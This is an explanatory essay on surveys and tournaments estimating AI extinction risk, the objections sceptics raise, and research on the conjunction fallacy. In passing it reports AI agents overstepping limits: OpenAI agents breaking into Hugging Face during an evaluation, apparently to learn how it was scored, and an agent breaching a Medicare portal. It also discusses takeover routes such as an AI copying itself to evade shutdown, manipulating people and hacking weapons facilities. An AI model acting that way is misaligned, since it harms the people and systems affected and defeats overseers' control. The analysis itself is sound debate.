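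AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The figures people usually quote therefore date from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release.

### The persuasion tournament

Most AI researchers have no special record of accurate forecasting, while superforecasters have that record but usually know less about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine the two kinds of expertise in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the 169 participants as having different claims to knowledge about humanity's future. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

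The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's reasoning and could revise its forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better. The accuracy prizes could directly reward only forecasts about nearer dates, because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to pay the winners and nobody could collect a prize after extinction.

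Grace and colleagues compare their own survey with a study in which superforecasters' final median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and AI experts' was 3%. Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. The exact size of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts is doubtful, because the study included few AI experts and the uncertainty around their median runs from about 0.5% to 10%. The groups also disagreed about extinction from all causes, which experts put at 6% and superforecasters at 1%, according to Karger, one of the study's authors, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

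Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped experts would contribute their knowledge and superforecasters their skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates. The groups did not converge, possibly because they already had similar expectations for the near future. Participants who were most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so discussing where AI was heading in the next few years could resolve only a small part of their disagreement about 2100.

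About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the experts may therefore have become concerned while learning about the subject, though this doesn't show that either group was wrong.

The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. More answers will be known in 2030, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* says these should show whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead have different views on long-term risks. Even then, skill at forecasting events in 2030 might not carry over to an event that has never happened.

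### Estimates in 2026

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The median is 10% if progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

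By these estimates, faster progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely. Panellists on both sides explained that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

Extinction must be less likely than this, because almost any event that killed everyone would first kill a tenth of them. The difference between the panel's 10% and the tournament's 3% therefore doesn't show that experts have become three times as worried. The panel's figure also applies only if progress is rapid. An overall estimate would depend on how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is, and an early question about this caused confusion. Panellists were asked to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress. After readers complained, the institute corrected its account,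 as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records.

Experts and superforecasters now hold similar views about how much AI will change the world. The panel rates AI's expected effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both groups also give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AI can do nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

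Superforecasters even thought it more likely than experts did, at 70% against 62%, that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The public gave only 35%. Yet members of the public were less likely than either group to expect AI to have a good effect overall, so they seem gloomier about AI in general, even though they think a disaster of this kind is less likely. The superforecasters' low estimates in the tournament were about whether AI would kill everyone, and they plainly do not think it is harmless or unimportant.

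### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their dispute together, to try to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned side had 11 experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Because the participants were chosen for their disagreement, the difference between the two groups doesn't show how widely expert opinion varies.

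Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population or economy tiny for at least a million years. The definition excludes cases where people permanently lose control but survive.

The sceptics' median estimate was 0.10% at the start, and the concerned participants' was 25%. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and talked by video. The medians ended at 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

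The institute examined several explanations for the gap and found moderate evidence against two of them, that people had not tried hard enough and that they had misunderstood each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. But one reader of the institute's post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, that survival "requires many things to go right".

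Different expectations for the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. The two sides largely agreed about the arrival of powerful AI, which the institute defined as AI that exceeds human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Sceptics gave it a 90% chance by 2100 and concerned participants 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

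The two sides were much closer when they estimated the chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about how soon such harm might happen. It is also about which outcomes count, because the thousand-year question included disasters that people would survive. Many sceptics found their own estimates of existential catastrophe this century worryingly high, although the concerned group's were more than a hundred times higher.

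The institute traced part of the remaining disagreement to broader worldviews. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

### What would change their minds

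Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted to see theoretical dangers demonstrated in real systems, while the lack of one by 2030 would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have progressed for years without the danger appearing.

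Even so, the institute calculated that one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. In an invented example, a concerned forecaster at 25% goes up to 27% if AI shows the dangerous abilities and down to 20% if it doesn't, while a sceptic at 0.1% goes up to 0.3% or down to 0.05%. They end up about 27 points apart if AI shows the abilities, even though the sceptic's estimate has tripled, and about 20 points apart if it doesn't.

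Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. Progress or failure in alignment research would change the concerned group's estimates most. The sceptics would change theirs if lethal technologies were developed or if AI were shown to seek power in harmful ways. The harmful acts by AI agents that Axios mentioned in September 2026 seem close to what the sceptics asked to see, but whether they would count depends on the details. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's effects on the economy in the next few years.

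Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have good judgement, but it can also keep a group's views from changing, because each member waits for the others to change first.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

The same division appears in Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, whose beliefs formed two clusters. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. Experts who agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to agree that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent. Experts who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

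These are tendencies, and the two groups overlap. Field drew a link between beliefs wherever the correlation was at least 0.25, a fairly low threshold. About 37% of the experts agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and some of them must also have been among the 77% (78% in the paper's abstract) who thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone can regard AI as a tool and still worry about what people will do with it.

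Many of the experts knew little about research on AI safety. A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem, and 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better. Some of this is ordinary specialisation, since 43% knew at most the name of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory.

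### Ignorance or self-selection

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know the term. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, while those who had thought little about them gave 5%.

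But knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (0.23) with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in it. People can also have the idea without knowing its name. While 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI. When Field gave the experts a short text to read, their views hardly changed.

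The adversarial collaboration is even harder to reconcile with the view that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. Its sceptics studied them for a median of 80 hours, and their estimates moved by 0.02 percentage points. Not knowing the arguments may explain why some researchers have never considered the risk, but not why well-informed people reject it.

Self-selection could also explain the correlation, because people who already fear AI have a reason to study AI safety and learn its vocabulary. Grace and colleagues give this as a reason for caution about their own figures. Field's survey asked people how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27, and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Field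 calculated the correlations for the whole sample, so this small group could account for a good part of them.

People who worry about AI are also more likely to take surveys about it. In a forecasting survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI describes its respondents' views as fairly common within the AI safety community. In the AI Impacts survey, which approached researchers individually and did not mention risk in the invitation, 38% gave at least a 10% chance.

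Selection can also work the other way, because people who think AI is likely to kill everyone may decide not to build it, which would leave optimists overrepresented among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) mentions this as a reason why AI researchers' estimates might be too low. The audience it surveyed, at a Harvard talk on whether AI will kill everyone, shows how selection can hide the effect of knowledge. Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject did not give significantly higher estimates than those who knew little, but the median for the whole audience was already around 50%, presumably because most people who found the idea absurd did not attend.

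Both readings are probably true to some extent, and a one-time survey cannot separate them. Researchers would need to ask students for their estimates before they encountered AI safety, then follow both those who went on to study it and those who did not. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel follows the same people over time, but its members already had settled careers when they joined.

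## The reasons doubters give

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports what Americans wrote when they rejected the 2023 extinction statement. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them whether they agreed with the statement and, briefly, why. Of these, 342 (31%) disagreed. One researcher sorted their comments into themes, and another reviewed the sorting. A comment could count towards several themes.

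| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or independent enough | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% (two people) |

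The most common reason was that other problems should take priority. The statement's wording probably encouraged this answer by inviting a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war ("It's not nuclear war bad", one person wrote), but many people also brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of older respondents. Many of those who wrote that AI is not a threat yet seemed to think no further argument was needed. One pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not even transcribe text messages reliably.

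None of the themes concerns the lack of an explanation of how AI could cause extinction, or the interests of AI companies, though one of the two people who mentioned a physical body wondered how AI could "possibly achieve it". Commentators ask for a scenario much more often than these respondents did, but someone who wrote only that AI would not cause extinction may have meant that they couldn't see how it would.

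The sample was not representative of the country, and Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons may be rationalisations. People don't always know why they hold a view, and they may keep it even after someone answers the reason they gave. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes something similar in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he says he had objections to the claim but was also partly avoiding the subject because he feared he would discover a moral duty to act. An AI researcher wrote in *Facing ai extinction* (2023) that colleagues played down the risk mainly for cultural and historical reasons, after several waves of hype about AI had come to nothing.

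### What each objection attacks

An objection can be sound whatever led a person to it. Doubters mainly argue that extinction is less likely than claimed, that the people warning about it are less credible than they seem, or that preventing it deserves less priority.

| Objection | What it lowers | Could a detailed scenario answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has said how it would happen | Probability | Partly, but listeners may find the scenario absurd |
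| People can switch the machine off | Probability | Yes, if it shows believably why shutdown fails |
| Machines have no wants | Probability | No, because the scenario assumes the aims in dispute |
| Physical limits and chances to intervene stand in the way | Probability | Yes, if it gets past each obstacle |
| Earlier predictions of doom failed | Credibility, and through it probability | Hardly, since the earlier prophets had stories too |
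| The warning serves the companies that issue it | Credibility | No |
| Present harms deserve the attention | Priority | No |
| Other threats are more pressing | Priority | Only by making extinction seem likelier or closer |

Critics have made most of these objections in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn three of the objections into formal arguments and find that none gives a compelling reason to discount the risk. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort many more objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". This assumes the sceptics are wrong, so the survey is more useful as a record of what people argued at the time than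 as a neutral assessment.

### "Nobody has said how"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He concedes more than doubters usually do, supposing for the sake of argument that machines want to take over, that they are superintelligent, and that nobody can unplug them. Even then, he argues, someone has to explain how this leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species", and he says he has never seen anyone in Coxon's camp do it well.

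Marcus grants so much that his objection applies only to the last stage, from loss of control to everyone's death. It counts against claims of extinction, but much less against the broader claim of existential catastrophe.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, thinks the vagueness begins with the hazard itself. He treats a risk as the product of a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. In this case every human life is exposed, but the hazard is just "AI", a word that covers many different systems, and it is hard to estimate the probability of something so loosely defined.

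People have tried to explain how AI could cause human extinction, but doubters find the existing explanations poor. Gowers mentions a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives example scenarios for each class. Marcus considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt he has seen, though he finds its account of the extinction weak.

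A better scenario might not persuade doubters. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, and the psychologist Steven Pinker treats its detail as a reason for disbelief. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he quotes its ending, in which an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones, under the heading "Really? Really?" He had already called most such scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to a co-writer of AI 2027.

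Another reply is that one can predict a defeat without predicting the moves. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) describes how, within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals at Go to never losing to the best. Someone could have bet correctly on the machine without knowing how it would win. But Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, so the comparison is better evidence that a stronger player will win than that an AI could kill eight billion people.

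### Off switches and wants

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and would turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would expect this and could copy itself to other machines beforehand, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. By 2023 Schmidt was warning of an existential risk from AI, though he was thinking mainly of malicious use.

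The answer works only if the machine is that capable. Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes him as saying that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replies that he needs no theory of intelligence. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last, and he sees no reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI will never overtake people, but it doesn't show that an AI could defeat every attempt to stop it. That also depends on what the AI can find out and which machines it controls.

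Gowers used to rely on a different objection, that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He put this to Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation in January 2025. He now calls his arguments from that time "layer-1" arguments, the kind that come to mind first and that specialists answered long ago. He thinks a doubter can still be right, but needs a reply to what the specialists have said.

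The usual answer is that "want", like "aim", need only describe behaviour. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung warns against expecting an AI to be like a human in every respect. An AI might go to extreme lengths over a silly test even though a person would not. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. People could see that the agents were pursuing a goal without deciding whether they felt anything.

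Evidence of this kind weakens the objection, which a story about a power-hungry machine cannot do. But an unintended aim is still far from a deadly one, as in Thorstad's example of green tea.

### Physical limits and chances to intervene

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by four AI researchers including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, makes the most detailed case that conditions in the world would make it hard for AI to cause human extinction. It starts with how species die out, and rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to destroy three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. One species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or altering its environment.

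They argue that AI can't currently do any of these. People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks. To manage without people, it would need fully automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres. Until then, a superintelligence would presumably keep people alive because it needed them, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. It also can't hunt people unless somebody gives it control of weapons, and it can't ruin the climate unless people keep building its infrastructure. People could notice the danger and step in at each of these points.

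Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence offer little protection, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people with persuasive messages and faked identities, and hack into weapons facilities. This argument is convincing about weapons but less so about supplies, since an AI with a great deal of money still needs people to run the mines and factories. Richards and colleagues anticipate the point about manipulation and propose teaching people to recognise it, as they now learn to recognise fraudulent emails. That seems a weak defence against something far cleverer than a fraudster.

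An AI's dependence on people may only postpone the danger. In the AI 2027 ending that Pinker quotes, the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence might decide to get rid of people once it no longer needed them, though they call extinction extremely unlikely but "not an impossibility". A scenario can therefore meet their objection if readers believe that AI could run an economy without people. Readers may doubt this because, as Richards and colleagues expect, robotics may advance much more slowly than software. Dependence also gives no protection against an AI that fails to see that it needs people, or against a person who uses AI to make a weapon.

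The earliest checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence. Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamper-proof computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues consider this more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. By September 2026 industry leaders were themselves calling for slower development. Those calls may not lead to a slowdown, but they make agreement look less far-fetched than it did.

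Some critics conclude that the danger comes from human failings, such as carelessness and malice, and that correcting these would make research on AI takeover largely unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting them would remove many risks, but point out that researchers may need to study doomsday scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The advice is also too general to be of much use if every harmful outcome counts as a human failing.

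### False alarms and distant dates

Some doubters note that people have often been wrong about new technology. In *Existential Risk?*, Andrew Ng commends the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that a moral panic follows each invention. People once feared that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies. Ng adds that the alarm of 2023 felt similar to that of about ten years earlier, when Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking warned of existential risk from AI. One respondent told Rethink Priorities that they had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".

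Past false alarms are a reason to trust the people giving warnings less, and so to lower the probability of extinction somewhat. But a list of false alarms leaves out the warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos. The passing of ten years also doesn't disprove a general warning that AI could one day be dangerous. Only a prediction with a date can fail that way, so dated scenarios are easier to discredit than the general argument.

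Sceptics have made bad predictions too. Alexander recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome the failures of GPT-3, which couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do it easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander notes that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. These mistakes about AI's abilities discredit forecasts that progress will stall, but they don't show that capable AI would be deadly.

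Some doubters say superintelligence is too distant to worry about, an objection that has lost more plausibility over time than the others. In 2023 and earlier, people were arguing that it was hundreds or even thousands of years away. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who recorded this argument, replied that safety measures might take just as long to develop, and compared waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. Even Marcus now says that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually.

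### The interests of the companies

According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, people who see the warnings as self-serving suspect that AI companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting the public from nearer harms, or trying to get governments to shut out competitors. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, explains that strict regulation would shut out competitors because newcomers, unlike rich companies, cannot afford to comply.

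Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, over half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and most of them were academics. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Yann LeCun, by contrast, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

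This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't answer two other versions of the objection. Marcus accepts that people in the companies believe what they say, but he thinks a decade of talk about doom has attracted investors and made the companies richer and more powerful. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that the industry has set the terms of the debate, so journalists assume the people who build AI must know best what it will do to the world. Engineers can sincerely fear extinction and still know little about epidemics, wars or how societies recover.

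None of this shows that the claim is false, since people can profit from a true warning. But most of the public can't check the technical argument and must rely on experts, so it is reasonable for them to consider an expert's motives and field. More detail will not reassure readers who distrust the source. If the companies published a gripping scenario, those readers could take it as better advertising.

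### Present harms

In *Existential Risk?*, Ng cites the linguist Emily Bender, who calls talk of doom a distraction from the real harms of AI, including "discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* have made similar arguments. Zack Korman makes a newer version of the argument in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), written after an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. He thinks the real danger is mundane and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a "machine god".

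A person can believe that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current problems and still think extinction fairly likely. But this objection assumes that attention to one problem comes at the expense of the other. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction has caused the effects critics blame on it, such as rising investment or lawmakers' neglect of current problems. They think ChatGPT's success explains the investment better. In 2024 California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. However, a few examples can't show how attention shifts across a whole society. Measuring that requires data on media coverage.

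The two aims can conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of rules against openly releasing AI models. These might help keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. A scenario might show why someone would want such a rule, but it couldn't show that the benefits would outweigh the harms.

### More pressing threats

The most common objection in the Rethink Priorities study also appears in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement. The reply questions whether AI is as pressing as the continuing pandemic, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine and climate change. It also argues that if industry leaders thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once, and it concludes that most signatories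 must think the danger is some way off. That inference is harder to make now that some researchers at AI companies speak of extinction within a decade and keep working.

Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation is too terrible to risk. If extinction is infinitely bad, then any probability above zero makes preventing it more important than solving any lesser problem. They point out that people don't normally set priorities this way. An asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing it, because it is unlikely and other problems are more urgent.

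But the case for working on AI doesn't depend on infinities. Gowers, who used to worry more about climate change, calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. How realistic that reduction is depends on the size of the risk. It would remove a fiftieth of the risk if the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is right, and more than a quarter if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right. If the risk is one in a million, a reduction that large is impossible.

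Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that society doesn't have to choose, because work on AI safety can go on alongside everything else. That is true of research, which needs relatively few people. It is less true of making extinction from AI a top global priority, which Richards and colleagues oppose, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year. To persuade a minister who is busy with climate change, a campaigner would have to show that the same effort would do more good if devoted to AI, and a story about how everyone dies doesn't provide that comparison.

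## How detail changes the probability people assign

A story about how AI kills everyone could change how likely a minister thinks extinction is, though it may not help the minister choose between AI and climate change. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people's estimates of an event's probability depend on its description, and that extra detail can raise or lower those estimates. Their classic experiments were about floods, elections, diseases and cars that won't start, not AI, so applying the findings to extinction scenarios is an extrapolation.

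### An earthquake and a flood

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to judge the chances of several events in the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Half of the students considered a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half considered an earthquake in California that caused a flood and drowned more than 1,000 people. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. Yet the students who considered the earthquake gave a higher average probability than those who considered only the flood.

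This violates the conjunction rule, which holds that A and B together can never be more probable than B alone. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). The rule applies whether or not A causes B.

That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. The averages in the table are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

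| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Event alone | Cause added for the other group | Event with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

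Adding the invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, while adding the rise in oil prices had a smaller effect. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that anyone who imagines a collapse in oil consumption will think of high prices anyway. If so, mentioning a cause raises the estimate most when the listener would not have thought of it.

### Why a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

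According to Tversky and Kahneman, people usually judge how likely an event is by how well it fits a picture they already have, how easily examples come to mind, or how strongly a cause seems to lead to its effect. People seldom count the ways the event could happen. Adding detail reduces the number of those ways, but it can strengthen any of the three impressions.

In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described an invented woman named Linda to 142 students. She is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared about discrimination as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers gave only Linda's age and sex, almost everyone avoided this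 error. The students who read the description had evidently been judging how well feminism suited her.

Another experiment is closer to a scenario about AI. Students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed an employee, and the other group's list added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The motive rules out killings for revenge or in self-defence, so the claim is narrower. But 50% of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who did not see it.

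In several problems of this kind, adding a motive raised people's estimate of how likely an act was if the motive explained the act reasonably well, seemed fairly likely in itself, and was not the first one they would have thought of. The motive that an AI might kill people to stop them building a rival AI meets at least the first condition, and for many listeners probably the last. Whether it seems likely in itself depends on what they already believe about machines having aims.

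Added detail raises people's estimates more often when it connects with the rest of the description. When asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age was that of a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Details that clash can even lower an estimate. Students thought it less likely that a man called Bill was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby than that either was true by itself. Pinker responded "Really? Really?" to the biological weapons and drones in AI 2027, perhaps partly because those details clash with his picture of the world, though he also has arguments against the scenario.

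### Disputes over the conjunction fallacy

Most people still made the mistake about Linda when Tversky and Kahneman changed the question to prevent a possible misreading. The students may have taken "bank teller", listed beside "feminist bank teller", to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore had another 119 people rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read the statements as alternatives, and 82% rated the feminist bank teller higher. When the broader statement said that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was a feminist, 57% of a new group made the mistake.

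Practising physicians did no better. When they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, on average 91% put a pair of symptoms, one typical and one untypical, above the untypical symptom alone. In one case, they considered partial paralysis in a woman with a blood clot in her lung, either alone or with shortness of breath. Sixty of the 62 who answered a follow-up question had understood that the patient could have other symptoms as well.

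People also make this error when they bet money, so misunderstanding the word "probability" doesn't fully explain it. Tversky and Kahneman had 125 students bet on which sequence of colours would turn up in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. A correct bet paid $25. One sequence was identical to another except for an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. But 65% of the students chose the longer sequence, which looked more like the die because it had a higher proportion of green.

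The wording matters more in other problems. In one version of the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When students were asked how many of 100 men belonged in each group, 25% made this mistake. The figure was 11% among students who first estimated the number of men over 55. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many people take "probable" in an everyday sense, such as "plausible", and that their answers are sensible given that meaning.

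Hertwig and Kahneman then tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In 2001 they reported that the effect still appeared when they asked for counts, though not with every wording. The two men still explained it differently. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated part of this work with 1,032 people and found the effect for Linda but not for James, a second invented character. So people do commit the fallacy, but how often they do depends heavily on the problem. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that they had designed their problems to produce the fallacy, so their percentages do not show how common it is in ordinary life.

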